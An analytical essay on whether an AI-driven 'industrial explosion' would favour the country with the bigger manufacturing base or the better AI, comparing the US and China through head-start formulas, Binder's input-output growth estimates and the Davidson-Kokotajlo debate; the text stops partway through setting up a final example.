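# Manufacturing capacity and who would lead an industrial explosion

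## What an industrial explosion is and what leading one would mean

An industrial explosion is a hypothesised period in which AI-run factories and robots build more factories and robots, so that physical output doubles in about a year or less, compared with every few decades at present. The name comes from *The Industrial Explosion* (Davidson and Hadshar, 2025), a research note from Forethought, an organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI. Davidson and Hadshar describe the note as rough.

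A country that went through such a period well ahead of the others could end up with most of the world's factories and their output, including weapons. It is far from obvious which country that would be, because different countries have different strengths today. China has the world's largest manufacturing workforce and deploys the most industrial robots, according to TRAILS's *AI-Enabled Manufacturing Will Change How, When and Where Goods Are Made*. But Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025) write in *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* that most of the computing power for AI, and most of the leading AI developers, are in the United States.

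### Why output depends on the number of workers

A firm that buys a second production line gains little from it until it hires a second crew, and factories can't produce workers. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, treats this need for workers as the main limit on physical production and uses it to explain why economies invest so little of their output. People consume about four-fifths of output, and most of the rest replaces worn-out machinery. Building factories much faster than that would leave them without workers to run them.

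In *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the funder Open Philanthropy, Davidson (2021) argued that for most of the last 10,000 years more output led to more people, who produced more output, so growth sped up. That loop broke when birth rates fell as people grew richer. AI might restore it, with machines rather than births adding to the workforce. Davidson defined "explosive" growth as world output growing by at least 30 per cent a year, and judged it "plausible but far from certain" by 2100.

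Artificial general intelligence (AGI), an AI able to do the cognitive work humans do at a competitive cost, would restore the loop. Binder argues that an AI able to do every remote job could also operate a robot, and that robots have lacked this kind of control. Industrial arms have beaten human arms for force and precision for over half a century, but they could neither see nor think, so engineers had to program every motion in advance. Machines already do skilled physical work when a person controls them, as with the remote manipulators that have handled radioactive material since the late 1940s.

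Binder also expects the robots to be cheap. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock and replaces labour at $30 an hour would pay for itself in six weeks, or in about six months if it worked forty hours a week. This assumes the robot is as capable as a person, and Binder says that current AI systems are not close to AGI. With such robots, though, factories could produce workers as well as goods. Binder estimates from US data on what each industry buys from the others that a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year.

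### Three stages and a first doubling time

Davidson and Hadshar divide the process into three stages. In the first, people still do the physical work and AI directs them. Workers might wear phones or other sensors, and an AI would advise each of them in real time and reorganise whole plants around what it learned. They estimate that this could make workers about twice as productive and firms about three times as productive. Output could double again as office workers move to manual jobs once AI does their old ones. Together, these gains would raise output roughly tenfold. That estimate is probably too high, because making workers more productive also makes their firm more productive, so the first two factors may overlap. The gain also comes only once, because there is a limit to how efficiently a person can work.

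The second stage is fully autonomous robot factories. Machines in many factories would make parts for one another, so the whole system would reproduce even though no single robot would copy itself. Many of the early robots might be humanoid because existing equipment suits human bodies. At this stage, the feedback loop closes and output can compound without more workers.

In the third stage, which is by far the most speculative, very small machines do the building. The reasoning is that small things are faster to make, just as bacteria multiply faster than larger organisms.

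Davidson and Hadshar expect the industrial explosion to start after an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI systems improve AI and progress accelerates. They expect it to come later because physical tasks are more varied than AI research tasks, data on how people do them are expensive to gather, and physical work involves frictions that software work doesn't. They also expect it to be slower than the intelligence explosion. AI algorithms double in efficiency every year or less and AI chips double in performance per dollar about every two years, while robot technology takes perhaps one to four years to double in efficiency. A developer that has trained one powerful AI can also run millions of copies at once, but the maker of a perfect humanoid robot would need years to produce a million of them.

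Davidson and Hadshar tentatively estimate that the robot population would take about a year to double at the start of the second stage. One of their two arguments uses 2022 data, when US manufacturing added $2.6 trillion of value with $5.4 trillion of physical capital (the note prints both figures as billions, evidently by mistake). At that rate, factories that made only more factories could reproduce themselves in about two years, and better management by AI might cut that to a year or less.

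The other route is to estimate how long a humanoid robot would take to earn back its cost. A US manual worker earns about $40,000 a year. A robot that worked day and night, at twice the average worker's productivity, would do $240,000 worth of work a year. It would cost around $100,000 to build, so it would pay for itself in five months. But robots multiplying at that pace would soon need new factories, which take one to two years to build. Davidson and Hadshar therefore lengthen the estimate to between one and two years, then shorten it to a year or less because AI would do the thinking that robot makers now pay people to do. They put less weight on this route.

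I̶t would be a mistake to lean hard on either number.

Both routes use prices from an economy full of human workers, and the first counts only manufacturing, although a self-reproducing industry would also need mines and power plants. The note is also slightly inconsistent, giving "on the order of a year" in the main text but a few years in one line of the appendix. For comparison, the world's stock of robots last took six years to double, and the fastest precedents that Davidson and Hadshar cite (solar panels, smartphones and electric cars) took about two.

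Later doublings could come faster. If robots become cheaper as more are built, Davidson and Hadshar guess from cost records in other industries that the robot population would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled. They put the shortest doubling time at days or weeks, by analogy with how quickly fruit flies and rats multiply.

### What economists expect

Most economists do not expect anything like this, as Davidson concedes in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). The best evidence on their views is *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed economists, AI company staff, policy researchers, forecasters with strong records and the general public. The median forecast in every group was US growth of about 2.5 per cent a year.

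The researchers also asked about a "rapid" scenario in which, by 2030, AI surpasses humans at most cognitive and physical tasks and robots can assist in any home or factory. Economists gave this scenario a 14 per cent chance, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the survey. Even then, their median forecast for 2050 was annual growth of 3.5 per cent, which would double output in twenty years. Morningstar's *AI Isn’t the Boom, or the Bust, Many Expect* puts the AI experts' forecast at 5.3 per cent, which is still far below explosive growth.

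Binder complains that economists usually deny the premise and assume that AI will stay weak. This survey is still relevant because its rapid scenario includes much of the premise, and Karger and colleagues found that experts disagree mainly about what very capable AI would do to the economy and much less about how soon it will arrive. Economists pointed to slow adoption, infrastructure bottlenecks and the historical record. But robots that can assist in a factory fall short of machines that staff the whole supply chain, and the researchers reminded respondents that regulation and social norms could delay deployment. Binder also measures physical output rather than GDP, since the prices used to calculate GDP would collapse if machines made everything. The survey is therefore strong evidence that economists doubt an industrial explosion will happen in the coming decades, but weaker evidence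 about how fast an economy would grow once machines could do all the work.

### Three things a country could lead in

If an industrial explosion happens, leading it could mean having the largest physical output, the greatest military power or the most computing hardware, and one country might not have all three.

A country's physical output depends at first on its industrial stock, meaning the factories, machine tools, robots, power plants and other productive equipment it has at a given date. Later output depends on how soon that stock starts to compound and how fast, so a country that automates earlier could overtake the one that started with the most factories.

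Industrial output adds to military power, and Binder thinks an automated economy would outproduce any rival in every kind of weapon and need fewer and fewer soldiers to use them. Sam Winter-Levy, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, doubts that this would amount to control over other states. In an exchange that Davidson posted in the comments under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, he pointed out that the US economy is 15 times the size of Russia's and 1,000 times that of North Korea, yet the United States cannot dominate either country because both could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Davidson replied that such a large economic lead would eventually produce technology that could remove a rival's ability to retaliate, though he acknowledged that this is speculative. Until such technology exists, a country could produce far more than a nuclear-armed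 rival and still be unable to control it.

A country's supply of chips determines how many copies of an AI it can run, and so how much cognitive labour it has. China already leads in installed industrial robots, but its humanoid robot makers depend on chips and software from the US firm Nvidia, as MERICS's *Embodied AI* reports. The US also depends on China. Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* describes a Chinese "chokehold" over magnets, batteries and other inputs that robot makers need.

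Owning the best technology is also different from using it widely. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a modelling study for the research organisation RAND, tracks separate gaps between a leader and a follower in AI quality, how intensively they deploy AI, hardware and, in some versions, capital. The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that economic power has gone less to the country that first developed a major technology than to the one that applied it most broadly (described in Stanford HAI, *What Previous Industrial Revolutions Can Reveal about the U.S.-China Race*, 2022).

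### Which countries each kind of intelligence explosion would favour

Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill link who leads to what drives AI progress. They distinguish three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI writes better AI software, and the main delay is the roughly three months it takes to train a new model. The other two are hardware loops, in which machines or chips help make more or better machines or chips. In one, AI designs better chips, which take many months to have an effect because factories must then produce them in quantity. In the other, AI and robots build more chip factories, which takes years.

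A software intelligence explosion would need only the first loop, in which AI accelerates its own progress by improving its software, with no growth in hardware. Davidson and colleagues think it would most likely occur in the United States, where most of the chips and developers already are, and that one country or even one company could end up with the power. If progress also required better chips, the United States would depend on allies in the semiconductor supply chain, such as Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands, which would then share in that power.

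A full-stack intelligence explosion, as Davidson and colleagues call it, would need more chips as well as better ones, and therefore mines, construction and energy. This kind of intelligence explosion overlaps with an industrial explosion. Davidson and colleagues think it is more likely than the other two kinds to involve China and the Gulf states heavily, because those countries combine a strong industrial base with governments willing to let industry expand quickly. A full-stack explosion would also spread power most widely of the three.

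This forecast is based on where chips and companies are now for America, and on a judgement about regulation, which Davidson and colleagues do not support with a model, for China and the Gulf. Setting aside obstacles such as regulation and conflict, they put the odds of acceleration at about 50 per cent for software alone, 75 per cent with chip design added and 90 per cent with chip production added. These odds leave a real chance that software progress stalls and further progress has to wait for factories. There is also a chance that a large software explosion comes first and speeds up the building of everything else. The country that had it would then enter the industrial stage with far better AI than its rivals.

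### Two answers and the evidence that bears on them

One answer is that the country with the biggest industrial base would lead. Growth compounds from what already exists, and the first generation of robots has to be built in today's factories, with today's motors, batteries and machine tools. SemiAnalysis' *America Is Missing The New Labor Economy* argues on such grounds that China is best placed to automate fully. Forethought's essay adds that most of the world's workers and factories are outside the United States, so most manufacturing after AGI would probably be too, even if the AI were American. Guo and Xu (2026), in *Why China can't win the AI-led industrial revolution*, argue that weak demand, overcapacity and persistent deflation mean China cannot lead. Those problems are serious for an economy that sells to consumers, but they would matter less in one where most output went into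 building more factories.

The opposing view is that a lead in AI would matter more than factories. Daniel Kokotajlo, a co-author of the scenario *AI 2027*, argues in the comments under *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* that if progress ran at 100 times its normal speed, a six-month lead would be worth about fifty years of ordinary military development. Rivals could not copy new products before those products were obsolete. He thinks that even a country as small as Israel might outgrow the rest of the world with such a lead, provided nobody attacked or blockaded it. Davidson agrees that this could work if the leader came to own more than half of the world's useful physical capital before others caught up in AI, but he doubts that factories could multiply fast enough, at least soon after the software explosion ended.

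No economy has yet run without human workers, so the evidence on this dispute is indirect. Researchers can use growth models to work out what follows from a given industrial stock, growth rate and head start, but those numbers have to come from elsewhere. Strategic arguments mostly concern what a leader and its rivals would do to each other in the meantime. National statistics and counts of robots show who has what today. It is harder to judge whether a country could quickly build what it lacks. The useful evidence on that question covers industrial clusters, know-how that workers hold but rarely write down, and the Taiwanese chipmaker TSMC's attempt to set up plants in Arizona. The histories of solar panels, batteries and electric cars show how latecomers have overtaken established producers. Embargoes on minerals and magnets test how much leverage a supplier has. Past wars and current arms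 production show how far industrial capacity adds to military strength and how often better technology has beaten it.

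## Growth models of starting size, growth rate and head start

Whether an early start in automation could make up for a smaller industrial base is partly a matter of arithmetic. Suppose a country's industrial stock doubles every T years once robots can run its factories. A rival has R times as much stock and will double just as fast, but starts later. To be level when the rival starts, the smaller country has to multiply its own stock by R. The number of doublings this takes is the base-2 logarithm of R, so:

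head start needed = T × log2(R)

China accounts for about 28 per cent of world manufacturing value added (the value of what factories sell minus the value of the inputs they buy) and the United States for about 17 per cent, so R, the ratio of China's output to that of the United States, is about 1.65. If output doubles every year, the United States would need a head start of about 8.6 months to match China. The head start would need to be much longer, about 3.2 years, if starting size were measured by robot installations. Factories in China installed about 354,000 industrial robots in 2025 and factories in the United States about 38,500, a ratio of 9.2. However, one year's installations are only a rough guide to how many robots each country has.

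The head start a smaller country needs grows with the logarithm of the gap in industrial stock, so a few years can offset even a huge gap. If output doubled every year, a country with a hundredth of its rival's stock would need a head start of 6.6 years. All the required head starts would be half as long if output doubled every six months, and twice as long if it doubled every two years. So the faster the industrial explosion, the less a big industrial base makes up for a late start. Binder relies on the same arithmetic when he writes that a two-year head start means four times the production.

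In this case, if the United States started a full year early, it would have about 1.2 times China's stock when China began, and that ratio would stay the same from then on.

A lead in AI might also shorten the doubling time itself. If both countries start together, the smaller doubling every Ta years and the larger every Tb years, then:

time to catch up = log2(R) / (1/Ta − 1/Tb)

If the smaller country's industry doubles every 12 months and the larger country's every 18, the smaller gains one doubling on its rival every three years. It would close the manufacturing gap in about 2.2 years and the robot gap in about 9.6 years. The second figure is hard to believe, because the smaller country's industry would have to grow to nearly 800 times its original size, and neither doubling time is likely to hold for that long. If the larger country also grows faster, the smaller one never catches up.

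### When larger economies also grow faster

Davidson's argument that one country could outgrow the world, in the essay for Forethought, uses a different equation:

Y = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

Here Y is output, Y0 is output at the start, t is time and k is a constant. An economy's growth rate under this equation is k times its output, so an economy twice as large has twice the growth rate. This is hyperbolic growth. Davidson expects something like it because machines would restore the feedback loop between output and labour, adding to the loops that economies already have. His basic case assumes that countries don't trade or copy each other's technology.

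If k is such that the smaller country's output first doubles in a year, that output would become infinite after two years. The larger country, with 1.65 times the output, would reach that point after about 1.21 years. The smaller country would therefore need a head start of about 9.4 months, slightly more than with steady doubling.

If both countries start together, the larger country's output is 1.65 times the smaller's at first, 4.7 times after a year and 56 times after 1.2 years. The larger country grows faster because it is larger, so the gaps in output and growth rate both keep widening. The ratio of their outputs grows without bound as the larger country approaches its limit.

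With a head start of ten months instead of 9.4, the smaller country would be slightly ahead when its rival began growing, and would then pull away. Hyperbolic growth therefore favours whichever country is ahead once both are growing, even by a little, whether its lead comes from factories or AI. The head start the smaller country needs is always under two years in this example, however many factories its rival has, because its own output would have become infinite by then.

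Real output can't be infinite, and the equation also makes growth accelerate faster than most evidence supports. It implies that the growth rate doubles each time output doubles. Davidson and Hadshar allowed one to five doublings of output for each doubling of the growth rate, and the cost record they cite for the whole economy suggests three. The table shows the head start under each assumption, again with the smaller country's first doubling taking one year.

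| How growth behaves | Manufacturing gap (28 to 17) | Robot gap (354,000 to 38,500) |
|---|---|---|
| Doubling time stays at one year | 8.6 months | 3.2 years |
| Growth rate doubles after three doublings of output | 8.9 months | 2.5 years |
| Growth rate doubles with every doubling of output | 9.4 months | 1.8 years |

Which assumption is right hardly matters for the manufacturing gap. Acceleration changes the size of the winner's eventual lead far more than it changes the head start.

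Runaway growth also occurs in the model in *Data-Driven Automation* (2026), a theoretical paper. Firms automate more tasks as they gather data, and output becomes unbounded in finite time even if each extra piece of data helps less than the last. But if households spend everything they earn and no capital accumulates, growth eventually stops. This gives some support to the view that data and software would not be enough for runaway growth without growing physical investment.

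Davidson doubts that a real leader would pull away as cleanly as his equation implies, mainly because of trade and copying. A single number for output also can't show bottlenecks, a problem Davidson and Hadshar acknowledge. Robots may get cheaper quickly, but if power plants or some type of machine do not, the slowest of these could hold back everything else.

### Binder's input-output study

The calculations so far assume a first doubling time of a year. The most detailed support for that number is Binder's study. He published a version for a general audience in August 2026 and gives the details in a technical series, *The AI Industrial Explosion* (2026). He uses input-output tables, which record what every industry buys from every other. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s. In 1945 he used it to project how much steel the United States would need in 1950, and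 his projection was accurate to within a couple of percentage points. The latest detailed US tables cover 402 industries in 2017, and companion tables list the equipment and buildings each industry holds.

The mathematician John von Neumann worked out how to find the fastest rate at which such an economy could expand. If nobody consumes anything, each industry's output can go to three uses: other industries use it up as an input, it replaces worn-out equipment, or it becomes new equipment. In symbols:

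x = Ax + Dx + gBx

The list x gives the output of each industry. Per dollar of output, A gives the inputs each industry uses up, D the replacements it needs, and B the stock of equipment and buildings it must have. All the industries can expand together at the growth rate g, which only one mix of industries can sustain.

Suppose an economy has a single industry, in which each dollar of yearly output uses up 50 cents of inputs and 5 cents of replacements, and requires 75 cents' worth of machinery. That leaves 45 cents for new machinery. Dividing 45 by 75 gives growth of 60 per cent a year, and since the new machinery is used immediately, output doubles in a little under 14 months.

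Binder does this for 398 of the 402 industries and adds two more, robots and data centres, to replace the human workers. In his central case, a $30,000 robot body does the work of about four full-time employees. The table gives his doubling times, converted from growth rates. Each row adds to the assumptions of the rows above it. "Round the clock" means staffing as in a wartime emergency, with normal stops for maintenance.

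| Assumption added | Plants run as they do now | Plants run round the clock |
|---|---|---|
| Robot and AI labour costs nothing | 1.1 years | 0.8 years |
| Robots and data centres cost what Binder expects | 1.2 years | 0.9 years |
| Mining and fossil fuels need twice the capital | 1.4 years | 1.0 years |
| Equipment and buildings take time to complete | 1.5 years | 1.2 years |
| People consume part of the output | 3.0 years | 2.2 years |

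The popular article gives a doubling time of well under two years with construction delays, and of 20 months if the economy reinvested half its output. The doubling time in the last row of the technical series is longer than 20 months because it includes construction delays and costlier mining as well as consumption. The article also claims that a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would not affect growth significantly. But in the technical series, if robots are ten times as expensive and AI needs ten times as much computing power, the doubling time lengthens from 1.2 to 2.1 years at today's plant hours. That is still very fast by any historical standard, but it nearly doubles every head start calculated above.

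Binder ran a coarser version of the analysis for 18 rich economies and got an average doubling time of 1.3 years, with 1.3 for the United States, 1.8 for Germany and 1.0 for France. China was not among them. When a reader asked about China in the comments on *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder replied that he had found no reliable data but would expect somewhat faster growth there, because production uses more labour.

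The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* argues that an economy which relies more on workers would grow faster after robots replace them. Decades of labour-saving investment have given American factories more machinery per unit of output, and that machinery takes time to reproduce. When labour is almost free, a plant with simple machines and many robots is quicker to copy. Binder estimates that the maximum growth rate of US production methods has more than halved since 1947. If he is right about China, its larger industry would also double faster than America's, at least until the United States changed its methods.

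Redesigning production for robots would speed up growth everywhere. Binder's central estimate is then a doubling time of four to eight months, which would cut the head start corresponding to the manufacturing gap to between three and six months. Construction delays would matter more at that speed, because once a factory takes about as long to build as the economy takes to double, faster construction raises growth much more than better machinery, which adds little.

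### The slow first doubling and the scarcest input

All these growth rates apply to an economy that already has the best mix of industries for growth, and no country has that mix today. In the United States, machinery would have to rise from about 1 per cent of output to 17 per cent, primary metals from under 1 per cent to nearly 7 per cent, and construction from about 5 per cent to nearly 20 per cent.

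In the second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion*, Binder therefore models how the US economy could get there, using a simpler 71-industry model and keeping living standards at or above today's level. He uses electricity and other utilities as the best single measure of the economy's size. With half of output reinvested, plants running round the clock and an average construction delay of six months, utilities take 4.3 years to double and another 2.3 years to double again. Sectors that start small, including the machine tools that make other machines, limit how fast the whole economy can grow.

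The 8.6-month head-start figure assumes that the early starter is already growing at full speed. If it begins with today's American mix of industries, multiplying its electricity output by 1.65 would take more than three years. So a large industrial base would help most at the beginning, when nobody can yet double output in a year.

Total wealth is a poor measure of that base. Binder's model allowed for tearing down existing buildings and equipment and reusing the parts, but this saved a few months at most. Much of what a rich country owns is housing, shops and hospitals, which are either in use or no help in building factories. A country with a smaller economy but more foundries and machine-tool makers could be better placed than its GDP suggests, since it would presumably have less rebuilding to do. Binder didn't model such a country.

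In Binder's model, machinery and metals start small but double within months because they receive heavy investment, while utilities start large, need a lot of capital and take years to expand. The head-start formula can be applied to each input separately, using that input's own doubling time. A country with half its rival's machine tools would need six months to make up the difference if their number doubled every six months. A country with half its rival's electricity might need four years. The shortage that matters most is then the one that takes longest to fix, even if another is larger. This is only a rough rule, since machines and power plants depend on each other.

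Chips are the disputed case. One commenter on the first part of the series thought that advanced chip production could be the main limit on yearly doubling, because the sector is very complex, has long lead times, and might not speed up with more money. Binder answered that chips are a small share of the capital an automated economy needs, and that a country could build extra capacity to offset the long lead times. But he granted that one of his larger sectors might contain a hidden bottleneck, and that he had not investigated this in detail. Another commenter suggested that older kinds of chips would be easier to scale up than the most advanced ones. Binder's small-share argument isn't convincing on its own, because an input that costs very little can still stop a production line if it has no substitute.

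Jones and Tonetti, two economists who model automation, make this general point with what they call weak links. In their model every task is essential, so even doing an infinite amount of some tasks leaves total output finite. Binder has a partial answer for tasks that only people can do. If humans still had to handle one task in twenty, workers released from the other nineteen could move to it, and production could grow twentyfold before running short of people. That seems right as long as the workers can learn the job. It also favors the country with more workers, which could produce proportionally more before running short of them.

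### Whether higher reinvestment would decide the race

A country can also grow faster by consuming less. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that authoritarian states might be able to keep reinvesting a larger share of their output in new productive capacity, and might be more willing to ignore environmental rules. An industrial explosion could then shift power away from democracies, perhaps decisively.

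In their example, automated factories can copy themselves in two years, and three-quarters of them make new factories while the rest make other goods. The number of factories grows by 75 per cent every two years and doubles in about 2.5 years. If only half of them made factories, doubling would take 3.4 years. A country that reinvested three-quarters would need about 6.5 years to overtake a rival that reinvested half and started with 1.65 times as many factories. If the larger country were the one reinvesting three-quarters, the ratio between them would double about every nine years.

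Binder agrees that saving more speeds up growth. In one of his examples, two countries start equal and could both grow at 80 per cent a year, but one reinvests all its output and the other reinvests half. After two years, the first produces about twice as much as the second. But he expects countries and companies to reinvest most of their output to stay competitive with one another, and in an interview for Forethought's *How fast is post-AGI growth?* he discusses why competition makes it hard to hold growth down. If everyone reinvests at about the same high rate, no type of government gains from it, and the outcome would depend on starting stock, starting date and how well each country uses its machines.

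His transition model partly supports his argument. With an average construction delay of six months, raising the reinvestment rate from 30 to 50 per cent shortens the first doubling of utilities from 5.3 years to 4.3. Raising it from 50 to 100 per cent saves only about two more months, because factories that make capital goods can't expand any faster. A democracy that reinvested half its output would at first fall only slightly behind a dictatorship that reinvested everything. A country that stayed at 30 per cent would fall further behind, and its delay would grow to nearly two years by the second doubling.

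The disagreement is about whether low savers would raise their rate in time. Binder is much less sure of this in the technical series than in the article. There he writes that a military build-up would push reinvestment up, that attractive new consumer goods or fear of catastrophe would pull it down, and that there is no good reason to trust any particular model of saving. Competition also works by punishing those who fall behind, and with output doubling every year or two, a country could fall far behind before voters or shareholders agreed to consume less. Binder's claim about competition is plausible as a tendency, but he doesn't show that competition would act quickly enough to cancel the advantage MacAskill and Moorhouse describe.

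Environmental rules could matter more than either side of this argument suggests. Binder estimates that, with plants running round the clock and construction delays excluded, an economy would double in 0.9 years if it burned fossil fuels at today's costs and in 1.5 years if it ran on solar power and batteries. A country willing to burn fossil fuels could therefore close the 28-to-17 manufacturing gap with a cleaner rival in about a year and a half. Its advantage would shrink as cheap oil ran out. Coal would last much longer, but burning it on this scale would do catastrophic damage to the climate.

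### What the models leave out

Trade is the largest omission. Binder treats the economy as closed when he calculates maximum growth rates, and his transition model holds net exports at their present level. The 8.6-month head start therefore assumes that the United States could use it without extra Chinese parts and that China could follow without American chips. The formulas also leave out embargoes and attacks, and Davidson deliberately sets aside the possibility that other countries would intervene by force.

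The models also measure time from when machines can do all the physical work, which may come long after AI can do the office work. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) gives an example with invented inputs, in which computing power grows by about 22 per cent a year and physical work takes ten million times as much computation to automate as cognitive work. Cognitive work is fully automated after about 11.5 years and physical work after about 92. If computing power doubled every year instead, the gap would shrink from about 80 years to 23. Even so, a two-year lead in AI counts as two years in the head-start formula only if it becomes a two-year lead in robots.

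*Explosive Growth from AI*, a review by the research institute Epoch AI, adds that new bottlenecks may appear soon after machines replace workers, and that models of this kind ignore institutions. Binder thinks such frictions would delay an industrial explosion by a few years at most, which he calls a rounding error given the uncertainty over whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. He may be right if the question is whether an explosion happens at all. But most of the head starts worked out above are no longer than a few years, so a country that was slower to approve factories or connect power plants could lose its whole lead.

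The person who reposted Moorhouse's 2026 interview with Binder on the Effective Altruism Forum commented that Binder's analyses show an industrial explosion is possible but reveal very little about how likely it is. This is fair, because input-output tables describe how much steel and machinery it takes to make more steel and machinery, not whether a government would let anyone build that fast or whether a robot will ever be able to do everything a toolmaker does.

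## Arguments over whether an AI lead outweighs a manufacturing lead

People who expect AI to matter most object that the head-start formula treats different countries' factories as much alike. They argue that a country with much better AI would design cheaper, more capable robots and factories that take less time to build, so its industry would double faster than its rival's. It might also invent weapons that make the rival's existing industry irrelevant.

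The usual historical comparison is the Industrial Revolution, when the first countries to industrialise pulled away from the rest. The Trump administration's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* asks whether AI could open a second such gap. Davidson writes in the Forethought essay that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution. A similar gain relative to everyone else would take the United States from about 25 per cent of world output to about 70. But Britain had both the inventions and the factories, so its rise doesn't show which would matter more if one country led in inventions and another in factories.

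### Kokotajlo's exchange with Davidson

Kokotajlo's claim that a six-month lead could let even Israel outgrow the rest of the world assumes that rivals would copy the leader's technology too slowly to catch up. Davidson objected that if AI makes invention 100 times faster, it should speed up copying at least as much, because imitators can take finished products apart. Kokotajlo answered that this holds only if both sides have equally good AI, and that he was imagining a rival whose engineers were still human or whose AI was six months behind. He also expects leaks and spying to decline, because hardly any humans would know the secrets.

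Davidson then estimated that, at the pace of *AI 2027*, a six-month lead would mean a millionfold gap in effective computing power. That might be equivalent to having 1,000 times as many researchers, who would also think four times as fast and be much smarter. He therefore accepted that a follower might copy too slowly to keep up.

His main reply is that if the software explosion fizzles out, followers will soon have AI about as good as the leader's, and they will have time to use it if the industrial explosion still has many years to run. Kokotajlo accepts the reasoning but expects the two explosions to overlap. He thinks that by the time a rival had closed the six-month gap, the leader would already have more than half of the world's useful productive capacity and could cut everyone else off.

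A country with 17 per cent of the world's industry, roughly the American share, would have to grow almost fivefold to match everyone else combined, even if nobody else grew. Doing so in six months would require its industry to double every 2.6 months. A country with 1 per cent would have to double its industry about every four weeks to match the rest in the same time. Davidson's doubts about such speeds would be weaker if robotics had longer to improve beforehand. Binder's central estimate of the doubling time, for production redesigned around robots, is four to eight months, and he expects growth to start much more slowly.

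The Israeli example has another weakness. Kokotajlo gave Israel 5 per cent of the world's computing power and the United States more than ten times as much, which he conceded would let the Americans catch up quickly. He then assumed that they would need six months anyway. In that case, Israel would sell software, drugs and films to the world and spend the proceeds on minerals and other materials for its new factories.

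Davidson also doubted that a leader could manage without existing companies. ASML, the Dutch firm that makes the most advanced chipmaking machines, could demand a large share of the profits, or wait six months and make a deal with the follower. Kokotajlo thought the leader could buy ASML, steal its data, or go to its suppliers and build the machines in under six months. Davidson replied that much of what ASML knows is offline or in people's heads, and that building its factories took many years of its suppliers' output. Davidson's position seems stronger, because building the machines from scratch could use up most of a six-month lead.

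None of this rules out Kokotajlo's conclusion. He thinks there is a 5 to 50 per cent chance that AIs will go straight to molecular-scale machines in under three months, in which case existing car factories would matter little.

### Converting car factories into robot factories

Despite this, *AI 2027* relies on fairly ordinary factories for most of its industrial build-up. In 2028 the American and Chinese governments both set up special economic zones, where AI plans production and officials waive red tape. In one of the scenario's two endings, many workers who have lost their jobs elsewhere move into the zones, and AI instructs them through phones and augmented-reality glasses. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million robots a month.

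The other ending describes the American side in more detail. The leading AI company is worth $10 trillion by then, so it can pay for the factories it needs with a fraction of a per cent of its shares. American plants build about a million cars a month. Converting a tenth of those plants might yield 100,000 robots a month, and the company expects to raise that to a million within months.

Kokotajlo and his co-authors model industrial conversion on how the United States converted its industry in the Second World War, and assume that AI management would make it about five times faster. They estimate that a self-sufficient robot economy would have a doubling time of about a year, partly because a modern car factory produces its own weight in cars in less than a year. The car factory is a poor guide because the comparison omits the plants that supply its steel, glass and batteries, but Binder's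 calculation includes such plants and gives a similar doubling time.

Even in this scenario, buying equipment, assembling machines and shipping them is slow, although AI designs the robots at superhuman speed. The method also starts from existing plants, so a country with more car factories could convert more of them. The American company still ends up with the better AI, because it has five times its Chinese rival's computing power.

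The weapons in *AI 2027* support the argument for an AI lead better than its factories do. One idea is a fleet of undersea drones that would follow enemy nuclear submarines and could attack them simultaneously. Perhaps a few thousand drones would be enough. If so few machines could remove a rival's ability to retaliate, the number of ships or missiles the rival could build would matter much less. But nobody has built such a fleet, and in the scenario both countries develop frightening new weapons and then negotiate.

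### Workers and machines for AI to direct

The case for manufacturing starts with China's existing capacity. In *Testimony before the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission*, Tobin (2025) calls manufacturing China's key strategic advantage and argues that it would let China outproduce the United States in a long war. According to the Commission's *Interlocking Innovation Flywheels* (2025), important innovations often happen on the factory floor, so China's current dominance in manufacturing gives it an advantage in later rounds of innovation.

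Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argue that using AI widely matters more than having the best model. They think models close to the frontier are good enough for most work in manufacturing and logistics, but concede that chips remain China's main constraint. Their argument fits today's AI, because a manufacturer loses little by using a model that is a few months behind. It would fit a software explosion less well, because a few months might then separate an AI that can design a robot factory from one that can't.

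Klaassen and McDonald put China's manufacturing workforce at about 105 million, against 13 million in the United States. Those workers would matter most before capable robots arrive, when AI directs human labour. Davidson and Hadshar estimate a tenfold gain in that stage, based partly on studies of existing firms. The best workers in a firm produce 1.5 to 2 times as much as the average, so they assume a twofold gain from better workers. Firms two standard deviations above the average are 1.7 to 3.7 times as productive, so they assume a threefold gain from better-run firms. They don't assume a larger gain from better-run firms because AI without good robots can do little about old equipment. The remaining twofold gain, from office workers taking manual jobs, is a guess. The three factors multiply to twelve, which they round to ten.

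A country gets the full benefit of AI only if it has workers for the AI to direct and plants for it to reorganise. Chinese manufacturing was worth $4.7 trillion in 2024 and American manufacturing $2.9 trillion, according to World Bank figures cited in The Strategist's *US can’t overcome manufacturing gap with China*. If both grew tenfold, the ratio would stay the same and the gap would widen from $1.8 trillion to $18 trillion.

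If only American factories had the AI, they would need 62 per cent more output to match Chinese factories, far less than the possible tenfold gain. A lead in AI could therefore briefly put the United States ahead in this stage. But the gain comes only once, and Chinese factories would catch up as they adopted similar AI. To stay ahead, the United States would have to use the extra output to build more machines before then.

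The United States could double its manufacturing workforce by moving 13 million office workers into manual jobs, while China would need 105 million to double its own. But the new workers would need machines. A plant that now runs eight hours a day can at most triple its hours, so a tenfold rise in output would probably require a lot of new equipment, which the United States has less capacity to make than China.

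### When AI and equipment need each other

Economists call two inputs complements when more of one makes the other more useful. AI and industrial equipment are complements because an AI needs machines to move steel, and a robot needs something to control it. If they are strict complements, whichever is scarcer limits output.

Some numbers from *A 2032 Takeoff Story*, a scenario with slower AI progress, show how this would work. In it, China is five times ahead in robots around 2030 but five times behind in computing power. Suppose that producing one unit of goods takes one robot and enough computing power to run it:

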